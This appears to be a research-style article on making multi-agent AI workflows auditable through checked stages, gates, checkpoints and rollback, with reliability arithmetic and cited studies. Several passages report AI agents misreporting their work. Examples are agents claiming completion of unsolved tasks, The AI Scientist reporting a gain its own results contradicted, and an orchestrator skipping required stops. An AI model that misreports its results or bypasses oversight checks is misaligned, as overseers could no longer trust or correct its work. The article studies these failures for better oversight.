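# Auditability by design in multi-agent AI systems: splitting work into stages that can be checked and recovered

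## What auditability by design means and how a staged workflow is built

Auditability by design means organizing an AI system's work from the start so that someone else can check it afterwards. It matters most for agents, which are language models that work toward a goal by calling tools (a search engine, a code interpreter, a mail server), reading the results and choosing their next action. A multi-agent system shares a task among several agents. These systems now take on jobs that last hours and involve hundreds of tool calls, and an early mistake can affect everything after it without being visible in the final product.

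The usual remedy, borrowed from older kinds of engineering, is to divide the job into stages, save what each stage produces, and check it before the next stage starts. A stage here means a bounded part of a workflow with a stated input, a stated output and a point at which someone can check that output (some sources call it a "phase"). People who build systems this way claim that they can find a failure, trace it to its stage and repair it, whereas a failure in one undivided run either goes unnoticed or forces them to start over. This combines several claims, some of which are much easier to support than others.

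### One task, run two ways

Suppose a city lowers the speed limit on some of its streets, and a year later its transport office asks an AI system whether accidents there have fallen. The job has four parts: collect the police records, clean them, analyse them and write a report. The true answer is that accidents fell by 2 per cent, from 1,000 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after.

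In a monolithic run, one agent downloads the records, writes cleaning code, counts, drafts the report and emails it to the city council in a single continuous session, with no saved and checked intermediate outputs. The run may well leave a trace, meaning a time-ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, but it has no intermediate point where the work exists in a finished form that someone can inspect.

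If the police server drops the connection and the program crashes, the office knows at once and loses only time. Engineers call a system fail-stop if it halts with a visible error. Suppose instead that one police district began, in the second year, to record light injuries under a new code. The cleaning step discards rows with codes it does not recognise, so 90 accidents vanish from the second year without causing a crash. The report shows accidents falling by 11 per cent, from 1,000 to 890, and the council extends the scheme. A system that carries on like this, with a wrong output that looks right, is fail-open. The following sections call this kind of error subtle, because the cleaned table is well formed, plausible and consistent with itself, and so shows no sign of a fault.

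The staged version gives each part of the job to its own agent. One agent could also do all four parts in turn, since dividing the work matters more here than the number of agents. Each stage ends in an artifact, which is a saved product such as a data file, a script, a test result or a report. The artifact must pass a check, called a gate, before the next stage may use it.

| Stage | Artifact | Gate |
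|---|---|---|
| Collect | Raw accident records, list of sources | Both years present, every column of the expected type |
| Clean | Cleaned table, cleaning script | Script gives the same table when run again; under 5 per cent of rows lost |
| Analyse | Table of counts, analysis script | A second agent recomputes the counts from the cleaned table |
| Write | Report | A member of staff approves it before it goes to the council |

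A handoff is the transfer of an artifact from one agent or stage to the next. Each accepted artifact also serves as a checkpoint, a saved state from which work can restart, provided the system records its progress. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) tracks progress in literature reviews by marking each stage as not started, in progress, completed or failed. If the analysis agent crashes, the system can resume, which means restarting from the last checkpoint, without downloading the police records again. If someone finds a fault in the cleaned table, the system needs a rollback, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint, here the raw records, and discarding the work done since. Restoring files does not undo the email to the council, because the email is an external effect, a change outside the saved workspace.

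An auditor is a person or AI system that looks for errors in artifacts and traces it did not produce. An auditor of the staged run would find that all four gates passed. The cleaning stage lost 90 of 1,980 rows, about 4.5 per cent, which is under the limit. The second agent's counts matched because it counted the same cleaned table. The member of staff read a tidy report. Staging alone caught nothing, because the errors a staged workflow catches depend on what its designers thought to test. A gate that counted lost rows by year would have shown that the cleaning stage lost none of the first year's rows and 9 per cent of the second year's.

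Designers also have to decide where one stage ends. *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery*, guidance for agent builders from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, advises ending a stage where the completed work has value on its own, such as a parsed document or a validated query, rather than where it is half-built. Stages that are too large lose a lot of work when they fail. Designers must also plan for changes to early outputs, which can affect later stages. In *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes each output, and the system validates it before committing it for others to use. When an output changes, the system can invalidate or recompute whatever depends on it. In the accident job, if the police file were corrected, the cleaned table, the counts and the report would lose their approved status.

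### What a gate consists of

The easiest gate to run is a format check, which compares an artifact's shape with a stated pattern, such as the expected columns and data types and a rule against empty files. A test runs something, such as the cleaning script on a small file with a known answer. A second agent can review the artifact with some judgement and might flag a rule that treats rows with an unknown code as rubbish. Human approval is slow and expensive, so designers tend to keep it for steps with consequences. Many systems combine these gates. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a six-stage workflow for coding agents in which the user approves each stage and a reviewer agent with read-only tools compares each artifact with a fixed list of defects. An inventory of files is also taken after each block of tasks to check for changes that no task declared.

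A check is a gate only if a bad result stops the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from an effective gate, whose decision changes what the system can do next.

The verdict also has to name the exact version it concerns. Suppose the cleaning agent spots a misspelt street after its table has passed, and reruns the script. The new file has the same name and location as the old one, so it is still marked as passed even though nobody has checked it. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Loop Engineering* how they handle this at MewDesign, the design software company where they work. Each piece of evidence is a record with six fields: the claim, the artifact, its version, the verifier, the result and the time. A task may close only if every required claim has a passing record for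 the current version. Human approvals also lapse when the version changes. In the one episode they describe in detail, a review led to a new revision of code that had already passed its tests. The workflow voided the earlier approval and evidence, and an hour later its review agent blocked the new revision because the automatic checks still referred to an older state of the project. One episode at one company shows that the rule can work in practice, but it is little evidence of how reliably it does. Jarmak would also have the verdict record the checker's version and which test environment was used, which makes sense because an improved test may fail a file that the old one passed.

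The evidence suggests it is unwise, though convenient, to let an agent decide whether its own work is finished. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an external check found the task solved in 44 per cent of them. Agents often overrate their own results, especially on matters of taste such as design. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a system in which one agent generates work and another evaluates it. Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran, quoted by InfoQ (2026), calls this separation "a strong lever" against overrating.

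Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, turn the separation into a rule. Agents may only propose that a task is complete. A verifier that can read the work but not alter it decides whether to accept the proposal, and doubtful cases stay blocked. If the verifier could repair the work, it would be judging something it had partly written. Nguyen and Tran cannot show from their data that the rule improves results, because about 98 per cent of the logged events come from a single reporting cluster and only 17 come from production. They also ran a further, experimental checker. Only 2 of its 518 blocking flags were correct, so it would have halted a great deal of sound work if it had been able to block tasks, and they kept it as an adviser.

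A separate reviewer also doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Pang and colleagues warn that a reviewer that shares the builder's premises and context may repeat the builder's conclusion. If both agents in the accident job have instructions to treat unknown codes as junk, the second will approve the loss of the 90 rows. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the weak point was the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the tasks, because it both ran the file checks and judged the results. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The rules required it to stop work each time, but it stopped in only four of the 11 cases. The agent in effect chose when to apply the rule, though the damage was probably small because most of the changes came from users' requests during the run or from the computing environment.

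### Two definitions of auditability

Gates act during the run, while auditability concerns what a person can establish later. Auditability also differs from correctness. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) points out that a correct result may rest on an unsupported claim of completion, or on work that a later change has made stale. In Salas's comparisons, workflows often reached the same outcomes with or without a layer that recorded such dependencies, but only those with the layer consistently kept the evidence.

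In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether a system complied with the rules and who was responsible. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened. They name five conditions for auditability and argue that an audit needs all of them.

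The first is action recoverability, which means that someone can reconstruct an action from the record. This is impossible if a log notes a database query but omits its arguments and the returned data. Lifecycle coverage means that the record also includes the context, such as retries, approvals and handoffs. If an agent tried to send an email, was blocked, changed the text and then obtained approval, a record of the final sending alone does not show whether the run was clean or worked around the block. Policy checkability means that the record contains the fields needed to decide whether the system kept a rule. If a member of staff must approve the accident report but the record has no field for approvals, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition and remark that it is not a deep result, but they are right that it has consequences,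 because somebody has to think of the question before the run starts.

Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain from the user through the agents to the tool. A record that traces the lost rows to a script, but not to the agent or instruction that chose the rule, leaves out the most useful part of that chain. The last condition is evidence integrity. The other four depend on it, because a record that anyone can edit undetected isn't reliable evidence. Nian and colleagues grade it from no protection, through logs that only allow additions and logs whose entries are mathematically chained together, to digital signatures. Recording at this standard can be fast. A tool they cite, which intercepts each call before it runs and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

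Writing the record is cheap, then. Reading it may not be, and the second definition starts there. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with an effort far below the effort of producing them:

*E*(verify) ≪ *E*(generate)

The reviewers may use only the outputs, the cited sources and a provenance graph, which is a stored map of the sources and reasoning steps behind each claim. A system fails if they have to rerun experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs. The motivating case is The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for running machine-learning experiments and writing them up. It reported an improvement in training efficiency although its own results showed 23 per cent more computing operations and 18 per cent more running time. The logs recorded what had run and what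 the results were, but independent evaluators still needed hours with the code and logs, almost as much effort as doing the research themselves.

The accident report can fail in the same way even if its log meets all five conditions, with every call and its arguments, every retry and every approval recorded and signed. To check the sentence "accidents fell by 11 per cent", an auditor has to search hundreds of events to find which script produced the figure, which version of that script ran last, which table it read, which earlier script wrote that table and which rule dropped which rows. The log contains all of this, but finding it could take an afternoon, and the auditor could probably have recounted the accidents from the police files in that time.

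In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States attribute the difficulty to the fact that a trace records calls, while a reviewer wants to know about claims. They propose storing each claim as a separate record, with a link to its evidence, the exact value taken from that evidence and the result of any check. In their worked example, a manuscript reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. A search for unsupported claims finds that sentence directly.

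For the accident report, such links would let an auditor trace the 11 per cent to the counts, then to the cleaned table and the raw records, in minutes. They would not flag the sentence, because the cleaned table does contain 890 accidents for the second year. The auditor would still have to compare the two tables and ask why 90 rows are missing.

The definition puts no number on "far below" and leaves unclear whose effort counts as generation. An agent writes its report in minutes, and few human checks would be faster, but Rasheed and colleagues compare checking with the hours an expert would need to do the research by hand. Their ban on rerunning also fits poorly with staged work, where rerunning a saved cleaning script may take seconds and be the easiest check available. Even so, the effort test covers something the five conditions miss, since people will not carry out an audit that takes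 too much effort.

### The recoverability claim and its three parts

According to the AWS guidance, "Monolithic workflows lose everything on a single failure." AWS says that when stages have explicit boundaries and saved outputs, a failure stays within its stage and recovery starts from the last completed checkpoint, while validation between stages keeps errors from spreading silently. A companion page, *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, places monolithic runs on the lowest of five levels of organisational maturity. AWS supports staged recovery with a service called Step Functions, which saves a workflow's state at every transition, retries temporary errors at growing intervals, and can restart a failed workflow from the point of failure without repeating finished steps. The guidance offers reasons but no measurements, and AWS sells the services it recommends, so the guidance is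 best read as a statement of accepted practice.

Most of these mechanisms suit fail-stop failures, such as crashes, where work stops at the point of failure. The 90 missing rows did not stop the workflow, so the last completed checkpoint contains the fault, and resuming from it carries the fault forward. Recovery from this kind of error involves three separate questions.

The first concern is detecting an error, which none of the gates did in the accident job. An error missed early also becomes input to every later stage, and even small error rates compound over a long chain.

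Suppose, however, that a councillor who knows the police figures objects that 11 per cent is too much. The office knows there may be an error but not where it came from, which is the second question. The collection stage may have missed a district, or the analysis may have counted the wrong streets. Saved artifacts should help, because an auditor can count the rows at each handoff and see where they disappear. A monolithic run may never have saved the intermediate tables as files.

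The third question is whether the office can undo the effects. If the raw records still exist, it can roll back to them, correct the rule and rerun three stages. This assumes that restoring files restores everything that matters, but an agent also has a context, and sometimes a memory and running programs, which are harder to capture. Starting again without locating the fault doesn't help, because the same rule will drop the same rows.

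A workflow cannot take back an email it has sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that external effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey coded expose any rollback mechanism. Even an ordinary resume is risky, because if the system crashes after sending the email but before recording that it did so, the restarted workflow may send it again. Pang and colleagues have their agents check for an existing effect before creating a new one, but their data include no deliberate interruption that would test this.

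### Where the idea comes from

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed database transactions that run for hours and lock other users out of the data. They proposed splitting such a transaction, which they called a saga, into short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, paired with compensating transactions, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, that amend their effects. The system guarantees that it will either run the whole sequence *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ or, after a failure, compensate for the completed transactions in reverse order, giving *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁. Compensation does not necessarily restore the earlier state. To cancel an airline seat, for example, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the old number would erase bookings made in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a broken saga to restart from save-points, an early form of resuming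 interrupted work. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied compensation to multi-agent planning, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes it for handling parts of compensation through prompts, where the model may hallucinate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating step can itself fail and may not reverse every consequence. For example, a second email can correct a wrong figure in the first, but it does not cancel the vote the council took using that figure.

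The other source is an argument in AI safety about what humans should supervise. In April 2022 the research organisation Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* and credited most of the thinking to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. It contrasts systems built from steps that humans understand and supervise directly with systems that developers optimise end to end on final results. For a literature review, the steps might be to clarify the question, search for papers, judge each study and combine those that pass. Ought preferred the first kind because the outcomes of long-range forecasts or policy advice arrive too late to learn from, and because a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure. Ought saw the central problem as breaking a long task into short ones that are each meaningful on their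 own, which is very nearly the AWS rule for placing a boundary. But Ought was writing largely about how developers train and build systems, whereas a staged workflow usually supervises only the steps between models that are themselves still trained end to end. Ought also conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that research on vision and language had already moved towards it.

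## The mathematical case for splitting work into checked stages

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to show how stages protect long work. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, and if he puts an unfinished one down to answer the telephone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

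If the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes nine in ten of the subassemblies he starts (0.99¹⁰). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch and Tempus only one. But Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption, against five for Hora, and he needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Simon multiplied these three ratios (1/111 × 20 × 20,000) and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

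That answer is too high by a factor of two. Jerome Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for an engineering course at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the mistake and Tom Leighton with the correct method. Each part takes *T* tries on average, where *T* = 1/0.99, and every failed try means rebuilding all the parts before it. The expected number of steps for *k* parts is therefore

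*S*ₖ = *T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᵏ

This gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had mistakenly used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly. The corrected ratio is still very large, but Saltzer remarks that Simon picked numbers that would make it large.

Tempus knows when an interruption has destroyed his work, which makes it a fail-stop event in the terms used for agents. But if Hora fitted a slightly bent wheel, the subassembly would still hold together and he would build it into the watch. The parable is a good argument for saving work in stages, but it doesn't show how to tell whether the saved work is sound.

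### Rework in a chain of stages

Suppose agents do a job in *n* stages, and each stage independently succeeds with probability *p* when its input is sound. If the final product is right only when every stage succeeds, an unchecked run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 stages and *p* = 0.95, this is about 0.36, so nearly two runs in three fail.

Suppose also that a failure shows only at the end and nobody can tell which stage caused it. The team has to rerun the whole job until it comes out right. That takes 1/*p*ⁿ runs on average, each of *n* stages, so the expected number of stage executions is

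*n*/*p*ⁿ = 20/0.358 ≈ 56

With a perfect gate after every stage, each stage takes 1/*p* attempts on average and nobody repeats accepted work:

*n*/*p* = 20/0.95 ≈ 21

Saltzer's formula covers an intermediate case, where a fault is obvious immediately, as in a crash, but the system has saved nothing. With *T* = 1/0.95 and *k* = 20, it gives about 36. In this example, noticing the fault early accounts for the drop from 56 to 36, and having a checkpoint to return to accounts for the smaller drop from 36 to 21. A team that saves every artifact but checks none of them stays at 56, unless someone can work out from the saved files where the fault began.

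Real failures seem more like faults that show up late than like crashes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the origins of faults in Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs. The median fault began 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median delay before a symptom appeared was 67 per cent of the run's length.

The advantage of gates depends heavily on the number of stages and on *p*, the probability that a stage succeeds. With 100 stages at *p* = 0.95, a run takes about 16,900 stage executions if errors show only at the end, and 105 with gates. With 20 stages at *p* = 0.99, the figures are 24 and 20, and few designers would consider that saving large enough to justify building 20 gates.

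Gates also cost something to run. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, add this to the calculation. If a check costs *c* times as much as the stage it examines, the gated job costs *n*(1 + *c*)/*p*. For the 20-stage job that beats rerunning everything as long as *c* is below about 1.65, even if the check at the end of the ungated run is free. But it is often better to check less frequently. If the system checks every *k* stages and rolls back the whole segment when the check fails, the expected cost is

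(*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)/*p*ᵏ

If a check takes as much work as a stage, checking after every stage takes about 42 units of work in total, checking after every fourth stage about 31, and checking only at the end about 59. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best number of stages between checks is close to the square root of *c*/(1 − *p*). Engineers already knew this relation from saving the state of ordinary computers.

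Zhao and colleagues tested these formulas on GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. The task was a chain of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied a number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model got 4.9 per cent of steps wrong. The formula predicted that 45 per cent of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did. With a check and possible rollback every four steps, only one chain in 100 failed, and the chains took an average of 25.2 model calls, exactly as predicted. The formulas clearly work under these conditions, but the task allowed a shortcut that a report on road accidents would not. The surrounding program combined each four-step segment into a single formula in advance, so a checker needed only one calculation to find the right answer.

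The value of *p* may also differ between an undivided run and a staged one. In a second test, the same model had to solve 16 mathematics problems in a row, each using the answer to the one before. It reached the right final answer in 65 of 70 chains in one undivided call, and in all 70 when it worked step by step with a check on each answer. This improvement is much smaller than the one from 0.36 to 1 because the model was good enough at each step to usually succeed without gates. Splitting can also lower *p*, since a handoff may drop information that a single agent would have kept, and some experiments have measured such losses.

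The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is probably that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares this assumption with the published results of coding agents. Verdent fixed 76.1 per cent of a set of software problems at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three attempts in the same context. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6 per cent. An agent that retries in the same context still sees its failed attempt, which makes another failure more likely. Starting afresh does not fully solve this. USEagent's success rate rose from 33.2 per cent with one attempt to 49.5 per cent with five fresh ones, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7 per cent.

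The second gap arises because some problems are much harder than others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones with different success rates. In an extreme case, 19 of the 20 stages always succeed and one always fails. The average success rate is still 0.95, but with a perfect gate the job never finishes. With a gate that misses one fault in five, the failing stage passes after five attempts on average, always with a wrong result.

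### Gates that miss some faults

Let a gate catch a fault with probability *q* and never reject sound work, and let the system rerun any stage that the gate rejects. An attempt is correct with probability *p*, faulty and caught with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and faulty but missed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The gate accepts correct attempts and missed faults, so an accepted stage is correct with probability

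*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Raising this to the power *n* gives the chance that the whole job is right. For 20 stages at *p* = 0.95:

| Share of faults caught (*q*) | Accepted stage correct | Whole job correct | Expected stage executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0.950 | 0.36 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.59 | 20.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.990 | 0.81 | 20.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.1 |

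Even a gate that catches only half the faults raises the chance of a correct result from 0.36 to 0.59, and it adds just half a stage execution. But the gates have to catch about 95 per cent of faults before the whole job is as reliable as a single unchecked stage. The last column shows that the number of stage executions hardly depends on how good the gates are, so a team that looks only at time and money could not tell a gate that catches every fault from one that catches half.

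The number *q* is an average over faults, and it was zero for the unknown injury code in the accident job. It also changes along the chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a detector based on the model GPT-4o caught 72.0 per cent of errors at the first stage of a pipeline but only 50.9 per cent at the fourth. By then, agents had derived new figures from the false ones and written plausible explanations for them. Gates at the stage boundaries left 16.2 per cent of the errors uncorrected, against 58.4 per cent with a single check at the end, though the reports also became somewhat less consistent internally. If faults get harder to detect as they move down the chain, a constant *q* understates the benefit of checking early.

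The last stage needs a gate on its output, no matter how carefully the system checks what goes into it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) considers checks on what an agent inherits from earlier agents. Even a perfect check of this kind leaves some errors in the output, because the agent can still make a new mistake after the check.

The table assumes that gates never raise false alarms. If a false alarm only leads to a rerun, most of the harm is wasted work. It is worse if an agent responds by "correcting" something that was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for this case. Let *c* now be the share of faults the check flags, *r* the share of flagged faults the agent repairs, *f* the share of sound stages the check flags wrongly, and *b* the share of those that the agent then breaks. Checking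 improves the result only if

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

At *p* = 0.95 there are 19 sound stages for every faulty one, so even a low false-alarm rate can do a lot of damage. Suppose the check flags 80 per cent of faults and the agent repairs half of those. If the check also flags 10 per cent of sound stages and the agent breaks half of them, each stage's reliability falls from 0.95 to about 0.92, and the 20-stage job's chance of success falls from 0.36 to 0.20. The experimental checker that Nguyen and Tran kept in an advisory role raised 518 blocking flags, of which only 2 were correct. Even if agents had fixed both real faults, acting on the flags would have improved reliability only if the agents broke sound work in fewer than one in 258 false alarms.

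### Layers of checks and shared blind spots

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses odds to describe how adding gates should improve reliability. If a stage is correct with probability *p* = 0.95, the odds that it is correct are 19 to 1. Passing a gate multiplies these odds by the probability that the gate accepts sound work, divided by the probability that it accepts faulty work. For a gate that catches 80 per cent of faults (*q* = 0.8) and raises no false alarms, this factor is 1/0.2 = 5, so the odds become 95 to 1. Three such gates would multiply the original odds by 125, because they would let through only (1 − *q*)³, or 0.8 per cent, of the faults.

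That multiplication is valid only if the gates miss faults independently, meaning that a fault that slips past the first gate is no more likely than any other to slip past the second. In the worst case, all the gates miss the same faults, so the later gates catch nothing the first missed, and 20 per cent of the faults get through however many gates there are.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple way to describe the ground between these extremes. In its model of nine voting workers, a hidden condition is sometimes present that changes the error rate of all nine at once, and apart from this they err independently. The same idea works for gates. Suppose 10 per cent of faults are invisible to every gate, and each gate independently misses one in nine of the rest. A single gate still misses 20 per cent overall, so a test of one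 gate would reveal nothing unusual. For the 20-stage job, the chance of a correct result is then:

| Gates after each stage | Independent misses | Half of each gate's misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In the middle column, adding a fourth gate, or even dozens more, would add almost no benefit. Aksu proves a similar limit for majority votes among agents. When circumstances give every voter a less than even chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Aksu also calculates that when the correlation between any two voters is 0.1, a thousand voters give about as stable an answer as ten independent ones.

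AI checkers' errors are likely to be correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists several causes: shared training data, prompts that steer agents towards the same answer, and agents' influence on one another in conversation. Shared evidence is another cause, and Aksu shows that gates that read the same evidence cannot together decide better than the best possible judge of that evidence. In the accident job, a hundred more agents recounting the cleaned table would have agreed with the second agent, but comparing the table with the raw police records would have added new evidence. How often real inspectors miss the same errors has to be measured, and the formula (1 − *q*)ᵏ is best treated as an upper limit on what layers of similar checks can achieve.

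### Voting through a million steps

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, applies this reasoning by making every stage a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A fresh agent handles each move. It sees only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position.

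No checker in MAKER knows the right move, so agreement between agents has to serve as the gate. For each step the system keeps collecting answers until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each agent gives the right answer with probability *p* above one half, and a single wrong answer attracts all the other votes. This is the old problem of two gamblers who play until one is ruined, and the right answer wins with probability

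1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

All *s* steps have to succeed, so the chance for the whole task is this expression to the power *s*. Solving for the smallest lead that gives an overall chance of at least *t* yields

*k* = ⌈ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Take *p* = 0.999 and *t* = 0.95. A task of a thousand steps needs a lead of 2, a million steps need 3, and a billion need 4. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds of a right decision by *p*/(1 − *p*), here 999, which almost exactly makes up for a task a thousand times as long.

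Splitting the work into single steps matters as much as the voting. If each agent produced *m* moves at once, two agents would seldom produce the same sequence, and the cost formula contains a factor of 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. With a 1 per cent error rate and 1,000 moves per agent, this factor is 1/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000. Nearly the same power of 0.99 made Tempus fail.

Meyerson and colleagues first ran GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it made no error on the same step both times. They then required the winning answer at each step to lead by 3 votes, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, though one step needed 18 rounds of voting. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but before filtering this happened much more often. The system discarded any answer that was very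 long or in the wrong format instead of repairing it. Such answers tended to come from confused reasoning, and discarding them reduced the number of shared errors. The independence assumption was therefore good enough for this task, partly because the system was designed to make errors more independent.

MAKER needs three things that few jobs provide together. The first is that the steps are known in advance. In the puzzle, the prompt supplied the whole strategy and the agents only carried it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They regard automatically finding a suitable way to divide a task as an open problem, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. In a related objection to Simon's parable, Saltzer argues that the right way to divide a system may be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

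Voting also requires answers short enough to compare. MAKER counts two votes as equal only if they match exactly, which works for "move disk 3 to peg 2" but not for a cleaning script, since two correct scripts can differ in every line. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples improved results by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

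Lastly, the right answer has to be more likely than any single wrong one. In the accident job, the question "discard rows with unknown codes?" has short answers that can be compared. But suppose the model wrongly answers yes 60 per cent of the time. The vote would then reach the right decision with a probability of only 0.23 if the required lead is 3, and 0.02 if it is 10. Extra votes would make the team more confident in the wrong decision, and the 90 rows would be lost.

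### Overlapping checks that locate a fault

In the models so far, each gate checks one stage, so a rejection shows where the fault is. Many real checks cover several pieces of work at once, so a failed check may not show which piece is wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, study such checks with mathematics from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct lost bits of a message from overlapping checksums. They treat a task as a set of true-or-false claims, and each check as a test on a small group of those claims. They use a method called density evolution to calculate the fraction of claims still unsettled after each round of messages between agents and checkers.

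Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step contains an error, and the agent assigned to it gives no verdict. A checker tests the first three steps together and reports a failure. Other agents have already confirmed the first two steps, so the error must be in the third. If the second step were also in doubt, the checker's result would not be enough to tell which of the two was wrong. A pass is more informative because it clears every step in the group. Designers who want to locate faults as well as detect them therefore have a reason to let checks overlap and to settle the easy claims first.

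Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that, for large networks, their calculation gives the fraction of claims that stay unsettled. They also prove that, under their assumptions, no other method that works from local messages and never certifies a false claim can settle more claims in the same number of rounds. Some small clusters of claims stay unsettled however long the agents continue, because every check that touches them has too many unknowns. Extra cross-checks can break up these clusters.

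An agent may abstain, a checker may return no verdict, or a message between them may get lost. The theory shows that a single noise level cannot represent all three failures. In one calculation, the three failure rates always added up to 0.50, but 0.10 of that total could be shifted among them. The share of unsettled claims was 15 per cent when the 0.10 was assigned to the checkers and 33 per cent when it was assigned to the messages. In that network, it would be better to make the messages more reliable before improving the checkers.

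The theory assumes that failures are independent and that the network of checks contains few short loops. In simulations with many short loops, up to 4.7 times as many claims stayed unsettled as the theory predicts. The theory also makes a much stronger assumption, that every verdict that arrives is right. Agents and checkers in this model can fail to respond, but they never make a false statement. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik acknowledge this and advise auditing a sample of verdicts before applying the theory to a real system. If wrong verdicts are more than negligible, most of their theorems no longer apply as they stand.

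They also define a correct claim as one that meets its checker's standard. Code that passes an incomplete set of tests therefore counts as correct, and so would the cleaned accident table.

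## Experiments that plant a fault in an early stage

Some faults will get past any realistic gate. To learn how such a fault affects later stages, researchers run a workflow normally, run it again with a known error planted in a known place, and compare the results. Engineers call this fault injection and used it on hardware and networks long before language models existed. Its advantage over studying real failures is that the experimenter knows exactly where the error began.

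In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether a later stage recovers from a faulty message to the extent that it can rebuild what it needs from the original problem. They call this property re-derivability.

### One wrong value in the first of four stages

The workflow solves arithmetic word problems. The first stage extracts the figures, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes the result and the last formats the answer. In the strict version, each later stage receives only the previous stage's message, not the original problem.

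The 120 problems come from GSM-Hard, a collection introduced in *PAL* (2022). They are school-level word problems with the numbers replaced by larger ones, so $23 might become $15,687. Bu and colleagues used four fairly small open-weight models with any reasoning mode switched off.

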